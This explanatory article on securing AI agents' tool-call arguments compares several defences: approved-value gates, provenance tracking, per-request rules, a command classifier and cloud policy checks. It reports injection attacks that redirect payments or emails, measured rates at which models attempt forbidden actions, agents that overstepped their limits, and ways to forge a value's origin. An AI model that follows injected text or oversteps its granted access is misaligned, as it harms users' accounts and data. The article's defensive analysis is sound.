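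All three packages control which tools the agent can call, but by default none checks whether the argument values are authorized. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. A developer can add a step that asks a person for approval, but has to know that the step is necessary. LlamaIndex works similarly. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but doesn't treat the call as a security event.

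Stripe's package also lets the developer choose which kinds of action the agent may take, and the Stripe key restricts what the package can do with the account. Within those limits, the package passes on the amount, the customer and other details as the model wrote them. Stripe's servers may make further checks, which Mellafe Zuvic did not examine.

He does not call these findings vulnerabilities, which seems fair because a general-purpose framework can't determine which accounts a company pays. But a developer who has carefully chosen the tools and defined the type of every argument could easily think authorization was finished.

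How much this matters depends on how often models send unauthorized calls. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models with injected instructions that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 low-cost models attempted the action 60.3% of the time and the 15 flagship models 18.9% of the time.

These rates count attempts in a test environment with imitation tools, where no money or secrets could leave. The rate of successful break-ins would also depend on whether an attacker could get text in front of the agent and whether anything stopped the call. The averages also combine very different results. GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4.5-air attempted the action every time, Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, and a few flagship models had high rates. One person wrote all the test cases, and several of the models are no longer recent.

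The wording of the injected text had a large effect. In a separate comparison, GLM-4.7 attempted the forbidden action in 28% of cases when the text made a crude demand and in 100% when it appeared to be part of the task. For Mistral Large, the rate rose from 3% to 46%. A developer who tries a few obvious attacks and sees the model refuse them therefore learns little about how it handles plausible ones.

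### Comparing each value with an approved set

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a small program between the model and the tools. It contains no AI model, and it reads its rules from a configuration that the company's staff write. For each call, it goes through five steps and refuses the call at the first failure:

1. **Scope.** The rules must list the tool. A misspelt or newly discovered tool fails here.
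2. **Authorization.** Some arguments have a set of approved values, and the value in the call must belong to that set.
3. **Money.** For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. **Repetition.** Some tools require an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a system recognise a request it has already handled. The key must come from the application and not from the model, which makes it harder for an agent in a loop to pay the same bill twice.
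5. **Default refusal.** ScopeGate allows a call only if it has passed every step, and treats an error in the checking itself as a refusal.

Suppose a shop's agent is allowed to change the account that receives the shop's income, and the approved set contains only the shop's own account. Injected text causes the model to name the attacker's account instead. The call passes the first step because the tool is on the list, but fails the second because the account is not in the approved set. When Mellafe Zuvic sent this call through LangChain's ordinary route, the account in his simulated shop changed, but with ScopeGate in place, the tool never ran.

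The protection works only if the model cannot write or change the rules. If an agent could add accounts to the approved set, the text that corrupted the call could corrupt the set as well. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the rules come from a model's output, even when staff first write them. This requirement is hard to meet for companies that now use AI to write most of their configuration.

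ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared unauthorized calls, which included disguised spellings, wrong types and odd amounts. An AI attacker then had 40 attempts and received the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused all of them. Of the other attempts, nine were malformed and two were harmless. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

The prepared calls exposed a mistake in an early version, which refused only amounts above the ceiling. Many programming languages have a special numerical value meaning "not a number", and any test of whether it exceeds a ceiling returns false, so the early version accepted it. The current version accepts only finite numbers within the range, which makes the check an allowlist instead of a blocklist.

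The results are good evidence that the second step works as intended, since comparing a value with a short list is simple. They are much weaker evidence about how often the gate wrongly refuses legitimate calls, because a gate that refused one in five would still have about an 11% chance of allowing ten in a row.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar checkpoint in a larger experiment, with four models and simulated versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. The checkpoint's rules can consider circumstances as well as argument values, for example by holding a deployment for approval if the agent requests it after hours. The data owner sets the most that any agent may do, and an agent's developer can only narrow that limit.

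In the main comparison, agents saw or disclosed protected data, or made a forbidden change, in 57.6% of trials without the checkpoint and 0.2% with it. The share of requests they fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, although some of the lost work should not have been done. On a measure that counts only useful work without a violation, agents scored about 22 percentage points higher with the checkpoint. The checkpoint also removes protected data from what the tools return, so checks on arguments account for only part of the improvement. In four answers, agents still worked out a protected value that the checkpoint had withheld.

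### Why an approved set suits accounts better than scripts

An approved set works for account numbers because a company can list the accounts it pays, and each number keeps referring to the same account. Checking the number against that list therefore ensures that money can go only to a listed account, whatever the model writes.

The company could do the same for run-job by approving, say, five maintenance scripts. The gate would have to accept only exact matches, because a script that was 99% the same as an approved one could still delete a database with the other 1%. Exact matching limits run-job to the combined effects of five scripts that somebody has read, provided that none of them fetches further code or runs a file that the agent can change.

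But the agent can then only choose one of five scripts instead of writing its own. Its argument could as well be a number from 1 to 5, and run-job has become five narrow operations under one name. That may suit routine maintenance, but it does not help a company that gave the agent run-job to deal with problems nobody had prepared for.

ScopeGate's money check has no useful counterpart for scripts either. A $50 payment to a given account does less damage than a $5,000 one, so a ceiling limits the harm. Scripts have no comparable measure of harm. A one-line script can erase more data than a thousand-line script, and a length limit would mostly stop long, careful scripts.

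### Following a value back to its source

A gate can also check where a value came from. This is useful when nobody can list the acceptable values beforehand, as with the recipients of an assistant's emails. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a system that checks the origin of each argument separately.

Fan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page has to influence the body of the email but should not influence who receives it. A rule that refuses any call containing outside material would block the user's request, and a rule that permits such calls would let instructions on the page redirect the email. Fan and colleagues prove that any check with a single trust threshold for the whole call must fail in one of these two ways.

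PACT gives every argument one of six roles. A *target* is where something goes, such as a recipient or a web address. A *command* is something to execute. A *credential* is a password or key, and *content* is text that the call merely carries. A *selector* picks out an object, and a *control* changes how the tool behaves, for example by making it overwrite existing files.

Every value has a record of its sources and one of four trust levels. The highest is for constants from the trusted framework, followed by the user's words, the output of internal tools, and external material such as web pages and incoming emails. A value may also have obligations, which are conditions that it still has to meet. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their records:

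merge(⟨O₁, t₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, t₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(t₁, t₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

O is the set of sources, t the trust level and B the set of obligations. Combining two values keeps every source and obligation from both and takes the lower of the two trust levels, so mixing in trusted material can never raise a value's trust. If the agent adds a summary of a web page to a greeting that the user wrote, the combined text counts as external.

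Each tool has a contract that specifies the role of every argument, the lowest acceptable trust level and any forbidden sources. Just before the tool runs, PACT checks that each value meets the required trust level, comes from no forbidden source and has no outstanding obligations.

| Argument | Role | Lowest acceptable trust | User names the boss | Web page names the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
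| recipient | target | user | user: passes | external: fails |
| body | content | external | external: passes | external: passes |

A single failed check blocks the call, so PACT allows the first email and stops the second. It doesn't need to recognise the text on the page as malicious. It blocks a politely worded injection in the same way as a crude one, as long as the record of sources is right.

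The list of sources matters as well as the trust level because an attacker's value can pass through several tools. In another example from Fan and colleagues, one tool reformats text from a web page, and the agent passes the result to a second tool that deploys a configuration. The reformatted text may have the higher trust level of an internal tool's output, but its record still lists the web page, so a contract that forbids web sources will block it. When the researchers removed this record of earlier steps, PACT stopped 80% of attacks in a controlled test, down from 100%.

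### The same check on a command

Suppose the tool is run-job, with a script as its only argument. The script's role is command, and the contract requires it to be at least as trusted as the user's own words. A script that the user pastes in and asks the agent to run passes, but if the agent copies the script from installation instructions on a web page, it counts as external and PACT blocks it.

The cases in between are harder. A user might ask the agent to compress old log files, and the agent might find their location in a downloaded manual and include it in a script. By the merge rule, the whole script counts as external, so PACT refuses it even though the location is correct and harmless. PACT could treat the outside material in the email differently because it was in a separate argument, but a script mixes commands and data in one string, which has only one trust level.

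Scripts that the model writes from scratch have no obvious source. PACT looks for an exact match with something the user or a tool supplied, and then for a clear transformation of a known source. If it finds neither and the argument is a command, it assigns low trust. A request such as "free up some disk space" would therefore probably end in a refusal, because no part of the resulting script appears in the request. This is a safe default, but the main reason to give an agent run-job is to let it write new scripts.

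A developer can avoid some of these refusals by splitting the argument. If a person writes the script for compressing logs and the agent supplies only the location, PACT can check the location separately from the script. Similarly, GitHub workflows are safer when they pass an issue's title to the shell as a separate value.

A script from a trusted source can also be unsafe. A user may paste in a script from a forum without understanding it, and PACT then records the user as the source. The check can establish that the user supplied the script, but not that the user would approve of what it does.

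### How well origin checks work in practice

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 scenarios in which they supplied the correct role and source of every value. PACT allowed every legitimate action and blocked every attack. This confirms that the rule is sound when the roles and sources are correct, but a company would normally have to determine them automatically.

A more realistic test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks. Software assigned the roles and traced the sources, with help from a language model in unclear cases. On the three models that the researchers describe as the strongest of the five tested, PACT stopped every attack, and the agents completed 38.1 to 46.4% of the legitimate tasks.

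The researchers compared this with CaMeL, an earlier defence in which one model plans the work from the user's request and another reads untrusted material but cannot change the plan. A special interpreter then carries out the plan and tracks where the data came from. Each cell below gives the percentage of legitimate tasks completed, then the percentage of attacks stopped.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACT |
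|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4 / 96.3 | 29.9 / 100 | 38.1 / 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4 / 96.3 | 28.9 / 100 | 42.3 / 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 / 88.9 | 30.9 / 100 | 46.4 / 100 |

PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more of the tasks than CaMeL and was equally secure. The security figures themselves establish less than they seem to. AgentDojo has 27 attack tasks, so 96.3% means that one attack succeeded. PACT's advantage over no defence is therefore one attack on each of the Qwen models and three on GPT-4o-mini, at a cost of 4 to 13 points of completed work. (For the other two models, the paper's main table puts PACT's security at 100% and its text at 96.3%.)

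The comparison may also be a little unfair to CaMeL. Fan and colleagues classify it as a defence that judges whole calls, and in the test with 17 scenarios they used their own reimplementation of its central mechanism. *ToolFence* instead describes CaMeL as a system that attaches information about sources and permitted readers to individual values. But *ToolFence* also reports that, with Qwen3-max, CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDojo while reducing completed tasks from 66.3% to 43.1% and increasing the average time per task from 6 seconds to 82.

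PACT's weak point is the accuracy of its labels. On 20 real tools, the automatic process assigned the correct role to 87.1% of arguments and the correct source to 77.4% of values. Many of these errors don't harm security, because PACT defaults to the more cautious label when the correct one is uncertain, which leads to a refusal. Giving a tool's output too much trust is dangerous, because later checks then rely on it. Systematic mistakes about roles are also serious. Security fell to 40% when the researchers labelled every target as content.

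A company could avoid much of this by having people write the contracts for its most powerful tools. People only have to write each tool's contract once, but the agent produces new values in every session, and tracing where those values came from is harder. In a long session, an agent may have to summarise its history. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that if the summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted, including the user's instructions. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or keeping untrusted results outside the summary and referring to them by name.

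The opposite error occurs when a system saves a claim to its long-term memory without saving who made it. Shah and Kathrotia report an earlier experiment in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label with each memory stopped the resulting unauthorized actions.

Attackers can also forge a source if the checker relies on text in a document to determine where it came from. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia describe, one planted line defeated a simple check in most of the runs that it would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was for the framework to record which call had produced each result and ignore any statement of origin in the result's own text.

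### Harmful text in a permitted argument

Fan and colleagues exclude two kinds of attack from PACT's guarantee. In one, the model chooses a dangerous tool and fills in its arguments entirely from trusted values. In the other, harmful text appears in an argument that is allowed to contain outside material. For example, PACT would let an agent send the user's boss an email whose body contained a fraudulent request for money, because the contract allows the body to come from a web page.

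The second exclusion is more serious for code. A contract for a tool that saves files might reasonably treat their text as content. The agent could then copy a passage from a web page into a project file and run the project's tests at the user's request. Each call would satisfy its contract, but a test program such as pytest would execute the passage.

A developer could treat a file as a command if a program might later run it. Most files in a software project fit that description, so PACT would refuse many ordinary edits that draw on something the agent had read. Alternatively, the developer could accept the edits and limit what the tests can access when they run.

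### Tying values to one request

PACT's contracts describe tools in general, so its rule about email recipients is the same for every user and task. *ToolFence* creates its rules for each request. Before the agent reads any outside material, a separate model reads the user's request and lists the calls that the task should need. For each argument, it specifies whether the value must exactly match something in the request, must come from a particular field in a particular tool's output, or is left to the agent. *ToolFence* also limits how often the agent can make each permitted call.

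If a user asks the agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, the rules allow one payment of that amount to that recipient. ToolFence refuses a payment to anyone else or a second payment to BillPay. The second kind of condition, which checks where a value came from, handles a request that PACT's default rule would refuse. If the user says to pay whoever is named in a certain bill, the recipient comes from a file and not from the user. ToolFence can permit a recipient from that file and refuse one from any other source.

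Nobody can list every necessary call in advance, so ToolFence sends a missing one to another model for review, which may add a permission for the exact call the agent proposed. The review makes ToolFence more practical, since agents under attack completed noticeably less work without it, but it also lets a fallible model expand the rules. Mellafe Zuvic's requirement that rules never come from a model would exclude both the review and the original list.

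On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, while the task completion rate fell by only 2 percentage points. The checks on argument values provided most of the protection in a harder test with Llama 3.3, where attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time with the full system and 24.0% of the time when the developers removed those checks but kept the limits on tools. ToolFence did worse against attackers who spread their instructions over several records so that each step looked like a natural part of the job. Those attacks still succeeded 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-max, compared with 76.3% without a defence.

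A check on origin cannot catch a harmful value that the user supplies. In one failure from a further test, the user's request itself gave the attacker's account number and described it as a new landlord's. ToolFence accepted the number because it came from the user. A list of approved accounts would have caught it, unless someone had already added that account.

Progent, a 2025 system of the same kind, is described by its developers as programmable privilege control for AI agents. According to Fan and colleagues, Progent and several similar systems mainly control the agent's decisions and its calls as a whole, whereas PACT compares the source of each value with the role of the argument.

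When the argument is a script, ToolFence's three conditions leave three options. The user can supply the exact script, the script can come from a named file, or the agent can write any script. In the last case, the rules limit only how many scripts the agent runs, and a single script may be enough to do anything the executor can do.

### Approving shell commands by name

Coding agents can usually run shell commands, and their users soon tire of approving each one. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of approval requests. To reduce these requests, users can set rules that always allow commands matching a pattern, such as those that begin with the name of a particular program.

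A rule of this kind checks the text of the command, but what the program does depends on its options, its settings and the files it loads. Many ordinary programs have options that start other programs, so a rule that allows one of them with any options may allow every program on the machine. System administrators face the same problem with sudo, a Unix tool that lets users run chosen commands with another user's privileges.

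For this reason, Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, drops users' rules that allow any shell command, allow a language interpreter such as Python with any input, or allow package managers to run scripts. It keeps narrower rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. The list of dropped rules is in effect a blocklist for allowlist entries, and Anthropic acknowledges that any list of dangerous rules "will inevitably be incomplete".

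For commands that no remaining rule covers, auto mode uses a second AI model, called a classifier, to judge the likely effect. Its instructions are to look beyond the command itself. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, for example, the classifier should assess the program. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

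In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something in the conversation as consent. For instance, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers auto mode much safer than having no checks, but arguably worse than a person who reads every command carefully. Auto mode has since replaced approval requests as the standard setting on most plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

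The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and tool results, which might contain injected instructions. This also removes the information that PACT and ToolFence depend on. If the agent tries to delete a job that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got the job's number from a search or made it up. The classifier also doesn't read files that the agent has merely opened, so it may be unable to distinguish a command that runs a harmful script already in the project from one that runs a harmless script.

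## Schemas, fixed choices and policy checks on the argument

Claude Code's classifier has to predict what a command will do, and its predictions are sometimes wrong. Schema validation is an easier task because it only checks whether the argument has the right form. A schema describes the fields an argument may contain and the values each field can take, and the gate refuses any argument that doesn't match.

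### What a schema can decide

*KEP-4153*, a proposal for declaring validation rules for Kubernetes objects in a standard form, lists the usual kinds of rule. A schema can require a field, limit the size of a number or the length of a text, and forbid duplicates in a list. It can restrict a field to certain values or to text that matches a pattern. It can also compare fields, for example by requiring the number of copies to lie between the stated minimum and maximum.

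These are all properties of the argument's text, so Rice's theorem does not apply and a validator can always check them correctly. But these checks cannot show what a well-formed program will do. AWS's *Data elements and parameters* gives an example from Systems Manager, a service for administering servers. A parameter called `commands` must be a non-empty list of strings, so a number or an empty list fails, but any shell script passes. Similarly, a schema can check that a container image's name is well formed, but not what the image contains.

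A company that wants more from validation therefore has to take the code out of the argument.

### Replacing apply with a narrower deploy

The hypothetical company with 20 services and 50 approved builds created a problem when it added `apply`, which accepts any manifest. It could keep `apply` and check the fields of each manifest, or replace `apply` with an operation that doesn't accept manifests.

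Continuing to permit `apply` requires a rule for every dangerous field in every object type the cluster accepts, and more rules whenever a new version of Kubernetes adds a field. Any field without a rule passes unchecked, so the rules together work like a blocklist, even if each one is an allowlist for its own field.

If it replaces apply, the company's platform team writes a manifest template for each service and leaves two gaps, one for the image and one for the number of copies. Callers use the operation deploy(service, build, replicas), which works as follows:

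1. The gate checks that the service is one of the 20, that the build is one of the 50, and that the number of copies is a whole number from 1 to 10.
2. The executor looks up the service's template and the image that belongs to the build.
3. The executor fills the two gaps and submits the manifest with its own credentials.

The template sets the command, service account, Secrets and security settings, so the caller can't choose any of them. The platform team no longer has to think of every dangerous field, because callers can't set a field until somebody decides to allow it.

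The new operation allows 20 × 50 × 10 = 10,000 different calls. This is more than the 1,220 that restart, scale and the old deploy allowed together, but it adds no new outcomes. A caller could already give any service any build and any number of copies with two calls instead of one.

A rule that compares two fields can further reduce the number of permitted calls. If each build belongs to one service and the gate refuses mismatched pairs, only 50 × 10 = 500 calls remain. The rule also stops a caller from running the search page's build with the payment service's credentials, which the original list allowed.

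All of this depends on removing apply from the callers' list. Callers must also be unable to edit the templates or approve their own builds.

The table lists several harmful requests and the simplest check that would stop each one, whether the request arrives as a manifest or as a call to deploy.

| Harmful request | Check that stops it |
|---|---|
| a shell command in place of the number of copies | type check |
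| a build that nobody has approved | fixed list |
| 5,000 copies of a service | field rule: at most 10 |
| a container with full privileges on its machine | field rule: no privileged containers |
| the search page's build with the payment service's credentials | field rule: build must match service |
| one copy of the checkout service on the busiest day of the year | none |
| an approved build with malicious code that reviewers missed | none |
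| an approved build that downloads and runs a script | none |

The request for a single copy of checkout uses a permitted value at a bad time, and a gate would need data on the day's traffic to refuse it. The last two requests are harmful because of what the build contains. The company still runs a lot of code under the narrower operation, but whoever approves builds now decides which code runs, instead of the caller. If they carelessly approve a harmful build, the gate will allow it.

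The main drawback is reduced flexibility. A manifest can express anything that Kubernetes supports, whereas deploy offers three choices. A team that needs more memory, a new setting or a job that runs every night has to ask the platform team to change a template, and may have to wait. AI agents would probably do worse too, since Mak and colleagues' models did much better with a shell than with a catalogue of tools.

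The templates and lists also need upkeep. Somebody has to add each new build and remove old builds with known security flaws, or a caller can bring an old flaw back with a valid request. HashiCorp's *Compare policy frameworks* mentions this burden in connection with Sentinel, one of the company's policy tools. Sentinel can't look up the currently approved values, so engineers have to write them into the policy or its parameters and keep them up to date.

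This pressure may lead a platform team to add an "extra settings" field that the executor copies into the manifest unchanged. Deploy would then have most of the authority of apply, though its name suggests less. It seems better to reserve apply for a few trusted people and for emergencies.

### Forbidding dangerous settings in a pod

Companies that still accept manifests can at least restrict the most dangerous fields. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three ready-made levels of restriction. The Privileged level has no restrictions and is meant for system software that trusted users manage.

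The Baseline policy is meant to block the known ways for a pod to gain extra privileges while still accepting ordinary applications. It forbids privileged containers and any use of the host machine's network, process list or directories. Linux divides the administrator's powers into separate privileges, and Baseline lets a container add only 13 of them.

Restricted keeps all of Baseline's rules and adds stricter ones. Containers must run as an ordinary user, give up all administrator privileges except the right to use low-numbered network ports, and have their requests to the operating system filtered. A pod may use only eight types of volume. This level comes "at the expense of some compatibility", according to the Kubernetes documentation, and a team may have to rebuild an image that was designed to run as the administrator.

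Neither level has a rule about the image, the command or the service account, and Secrets are among the eight volume types that Restricted permits. In the earlier example, an engineer took control of a cluster by creating a Job that ran as *installer*. That Job could satisfy every rule in Restricted. The standards mostly protect the machine that runs the pod, so they do little to limit the permissions a pod can use through the API server.

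Administrators choose a level for each namespace with a label. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a user who can change a namespace's labels may be able to select a looser level than the administrators intended.

### Admission policies

Administrators can write their own rules for the remaining fields. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* explains how to write them as short expressions in a language called CEL. The standard example rejects any Deployment with more than five copies. A policy has no effect without a second object, the binding, which determines where the policy applies and can supply its values. One policy might therefore allow 3 copies in test namespaces and 100 everywhere else.

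An administrator could require every pod in the shop namespace to run as *viewer* and use an image from a fixed list. The *viewer* rule would limit which identity a user can give a pod, roughly as PassRole limits which roles a user can give an AWS service.

A few settings determine whether such a policy restricts anyone. The binding can set the server to deny a request that breaks the rule, or only to warn the user or record the violation in the audit log. An administrator might reasonably start with warnings to find out which applications the rule would break, but the policy restricts nobody until the administrator changes the setting to deny. If an expression causes an error, the server denies the request by default, but the policy's author can choose to ignore errors.

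A policy applies only to the types of object it names, so a rule about Deployments does not apply to a pod that a user creates directly. A rule about pods covers both that pod and those created through Deployments, because the controllers behind Deployments also have to submit their pods to the API server.

Kubernetes admission control first runs the controllers that may change an object and then those that may only accept or reject it, so the final checks apply to the version that the server will store. A rejected pod never runs. Requests to read objects skip admission control, so an admission policy can't make up for a role that lets too many people read Secrets.

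Policies are ordinary objects in the cluster, so a user with enough privileges can delete them, and a new cluster has none until somebody creates them. One ordinary policy can't protect another, because Kubernetes exempts policies from these checks so that a faulty rule can't prevent its own repair.

In version 1.36, Kubernetes introduced an experimental alternative in which the API server loads policies from files on its own disk before it accepts any requests. Nobody can delete these policies through the API, and they can also protect the ordinary ones. An administrator corrects a faulty rule by editing the file. These policies are less convenient because they can't take values from objects in the cluster, and administrators have to keep each API server's copy of the files identical.

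### Runbooks with declared parameters

Cloud providers offer ready-made ways to build narrow operations like deploy. In AWS Systems Manager, a runbook is a document that fixes a series of steps and declares the parameters that callers may supply. One example runbook from AWS turns on encryption for a storage bucket. The caller gives the bucket's name and can choose the encryption algorithm, but the runbook already contains the call to the storage service.

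The caller can also name the role the runbook runs under. An owner who wants to control the credentials as well as the steps could write the role into the runbook instead.

A runbook's owner can attach a list of allowed values or a pattern to a parameter, and AWS will not start the run if the caller's value doesn't fit. For example, a pattern can require a server ID to be "i-" followed by 8 or 17 hexadecimal digits. This keeps shell commands out of the field, but the ID of every server the company has fits the pattern, so it doesn't stop a caller from choosing the payroll server. Preventing that requires a list of allowed servers or a role that has no access to the payroll server.

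AWS usually checks whether a value has the right type for an action only when a runbook reaches that action. A runbook with a value of the wrong type in its third step could therefore fail after the first two steps have already changed something.

### HashiCorp's guardrails

Terraform's preview, called a plan, should be well suited to policy checks because it lists the exact changes Terraform proposes. HCP Terraform supports two policy tools that read the plan, Sentinel and Open Policy Agent (OPA). A company can use either to reject a plan that creates an unencrypted database or opens a port to the whole internet.

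HashiCorp's *Run states and stages* places both checks after `plan` and before `apply`. By then, Terraform has already started the providers and any programs that the data sources call. A policy that bans the External provider could stop the run before `apply`, but the provider might already have run the program that the policy was meant to block.

HashiCorp describes its policy checks as "a guide or set of guardrails, not a security boundary", and says they are not designed to stop malicious configurations from running. Checks on the plan help people who are trying to follow the rules, because mistakes such as an open port appear there. They don't catch a hostile program that copies credentials while `plan` runs, because the copying leaves no trace in the plan.

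A user with the right permission can also override a failed OPA policy or a failed Sentinel policy marked "soft-mandatory", but not a Sentinel policy marked "hard-mandatory". Allowing overrides is reasonable for a guardrail, because rules written in advance will sometimes block an urgent repair.

HashiCorp's *Terraform policy* describes a newer framework that can check the source and version of each provider and module during `init`, before Terraform downloads them. The framework became generally available on 27 October 2026, according to HashiCorp's *Changelog*. A company can use it to refuse an unknown provider before any of the provider's code runs, which addresses much of the risk described in the Atlantis documentation. If External is on the approved list, though, its programs will still run during `plan`.

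HCP Terraform can also send the configuration files to an outside checker before planning begins. If the company makes this check mandatory, the run ends when the checker rejects the files or fails to report a status within ten minutes. The checker has to work without the list of concrete changes, and the company has to trust it with everything in the files.

The table compares what each check reads and whether code that the caller supplied could already have run.

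| Check | What it reads | Could the caller's code have run already? |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes admission policy | the manifest | no |
| AWS allowed values and patterns | the parameters | no |
| Terraform policy during `init` | the source and version of providers and modules | no |
| outside checker before `plan` | the configuration files | no |
| Sentinel or OPA | the finished plan | yes |
| Terraform policy after `apply` | the resulting infrastructure | yes, and Terraform has made the changes |

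The check after `apply` exists because some values, such as the address of a new server, aren't known until then. It can only report a violation, which somebody then has to fix.

### When the checker and the interpreter disagree

Even a check that runs early enough can fail if the checker and the interpreter parse the same text differently. Suppose a manifest gives the number of copies twice, first as 5 and then as 500. If the checker keeps the first value and the interpreter keeps the last, the checker approves five copies and the interpreter starts 500, even though each program follows its own rules correctly.

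Unknown fields cause a less visible version of this problem. If an engineer misspells the name of a security setting, a lenient parser drops the field without a warning. The setting looks right to a colleague who reviews the file, but it never takes effect.

Kubernetes' *KEP-2885* proposed letting the API server detect unknown and duplicate fields, with a choice between ignoring them, warning about them and refusing the request. When the feature became standard, Kubernetes (2023) set its command-line tool to refuse requests with such fields, but controllers only get a warning by default. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* explains that Kubernetes also refuses files holding the new disk-based policies if they contain unknown or duplicate fields.

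Disagreement is especially likely when one program translates an argument into the language of another. An Ingress is a Kubernetes object that describes how outside traffic reaches an application. The controller ingress-nginx, which more than 40% of clusters used in early 2025, translates these objects into configuration for the web server nginx. Kubernetes' *Ingress-nginx CVE-2025-1974* (2025) announced fixes for four flaws in how ingress-nginx handled that configuration. A specially written Ingress could make nginx misbehave and reveal Secrets. By default, ingress-nginx could read every Secret in the cluster, so permission to create an Ingress was often enough to take over the cluster.

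A fifth flaw was in ingress-nginx's admission controller, which checked Ingress objects in advance and warned users about mistakes. Anything on the cluster's pod network could use the admission controller to exploit flaws of the same kind, without credentials or permission to create an Ingress. The flaw received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The best temporary protection for administrators who couldn't install the fix immediately was to turn the admission controller off.

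A checker that partly interprets an argument to judge it is also an executor, so it needs the same limits on its credentials and network access as the program it is supposed to protect.

One standard remedy for disagreement between parsers is to parse the text once and pass on the parsed form, so that later components never receive the original text. In the narrowed deploy operation, for example, the executor builds the manifest from three values that the gate has already checked. Another standard remedy is to refuse unknown and duplicate fields, which are where parsers most easily differ.

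The third remedy is to pass values as data instead of pasting them into scripts. AWS runbooks have a setting that puts a parameter's value into an environment variable. AWS recommends it as protection against command injection because the system then treats the value as literal text. GitHub workflows can pass issue titles the same way. This protects only values that are meant to be data, because the shell will still run a parameter that is itself the script.

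Sometimes two parsers are unavoidable. AWS checks each value against its pattern with a Java library when it receives the request, and again with a Go library on the server that will run the commands. A value has to pass both checks, so it is refused if the libraries disagree.

### Approved names for unchecked code

A checker can also read a field correctly and still miss the code that the field refers to. In one AWS example, a runbook gets its default commands from an entry in Parameter Store, a service for shared settings. Anyone who can edit that entry can change what the runbook does without changing the runbook or the caller's request. A review of who can edit or start the runbook would miss that person, much as an audit of permissions misses Miller and Shapiro's Bob.

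A policy check may cover only some of the references in an argument. Kubernetes has an optional admission controller that sends the names of a pod's container images to an outside service for approval. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the controller does not send the names of images that the pod mounts as volumes. An approved program could therefore load files from an image that the service has not checked.

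The same controller passes on notes that the user attached to the pod, such as a request to override the policy in an emergency. Kubernetes doesn't validate these notes, so an approval service that accepted them without checking would let callers grant their own exceptions. Administrators also have to decide what happens when the service is unavailable, and the sample configuration in the documentation allows the images in that case.

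The usual remedy is to approve content by its hash instead of its name. AWS runbooks can do this for attached scripts by recording each file's checksum, and the table of approved builds behind deploy should do it for images. A caller who asks for build 17 then gets exactly the image that somebody approved. But if that image downloads a script when it starts, it can still do something different every time it runs.

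## Configuration languages that limit what an argument can compute

A company can accept programs in a language that can calculate but cannot express certain actions, such as opening a file or looping forever. If it accepted only values from an approved list, a team that wanted ten copies of a service in production and two everywhere else would have to enter each number by hand. A script could calculate the numbers, but it could also do anything else the executor can do.

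Rice's theorem does not rule out this approach, because every program in the language obeys the language's restrictions. The gate only has to check that the argument is written in that language.

### What such a language can guarantee

A language guarantees termination if every program in it finishes. It is pure if a program can only compute a result from the values it receives, with no access to files, networks or the clock. It is deterministic if the same input always produces the same result. Its resource use is bounded if someone can calculate, before running a program, the most time or memory it will need.

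A guarantee that a program will finish is much weaker than a limit on how many steps it takes. A program with ten nested loops, each over 1,000 items, will finish, but it takes at least 10^30 steps. At a billion steps a second, that is about 2,000 times the age of the universe.

### One deployment rule in CEL

Kubernetes uses the Common Expression Language (CEL) for its admission policies and describes a CEL program as a single expression that evaluates to a single value. CEL has no general loops, so an expression can test every item in a list but can't repeat a step indefinitely. It also can't change the data it reads.

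Suppose the company with 50 approved builds wants to reject any Deployment that has more than ten copies or uses an unapproved image. In CEL style, the rule might be:

`copies <= 10 && images.all(i, i in approved)`

The second half requires every image in the manifest to be on the approved list. If the schema allows at most 5 images per manifest, the rule needs at most 5 × 50 = 250 name comparisons and one number comparison. The table compares what the company can know in advance about this rule and about an arbitrary script submitted for the same purpose.

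| Question | CEL expression | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Will it finish? | yes | no general way to tell |
| What can it read? | the manifest and the approved list | anything the executor can read |
| What can it change? | nothing | anything the executor can change |
| Will the same manifest and list get the same answer tomorrow? | yes | perhaps not, as it might check the date |
| How many comparisons can it make? | 251 | no general limit |
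| Is it the rule the company needs? | a person has to judge | a person has to judge |

A colleague could read a ten-line script and reasonably conclude that it is harmless, but someone would have to do this for every new script. CEL's restrictions, by contrast, apply to every expression submitted.

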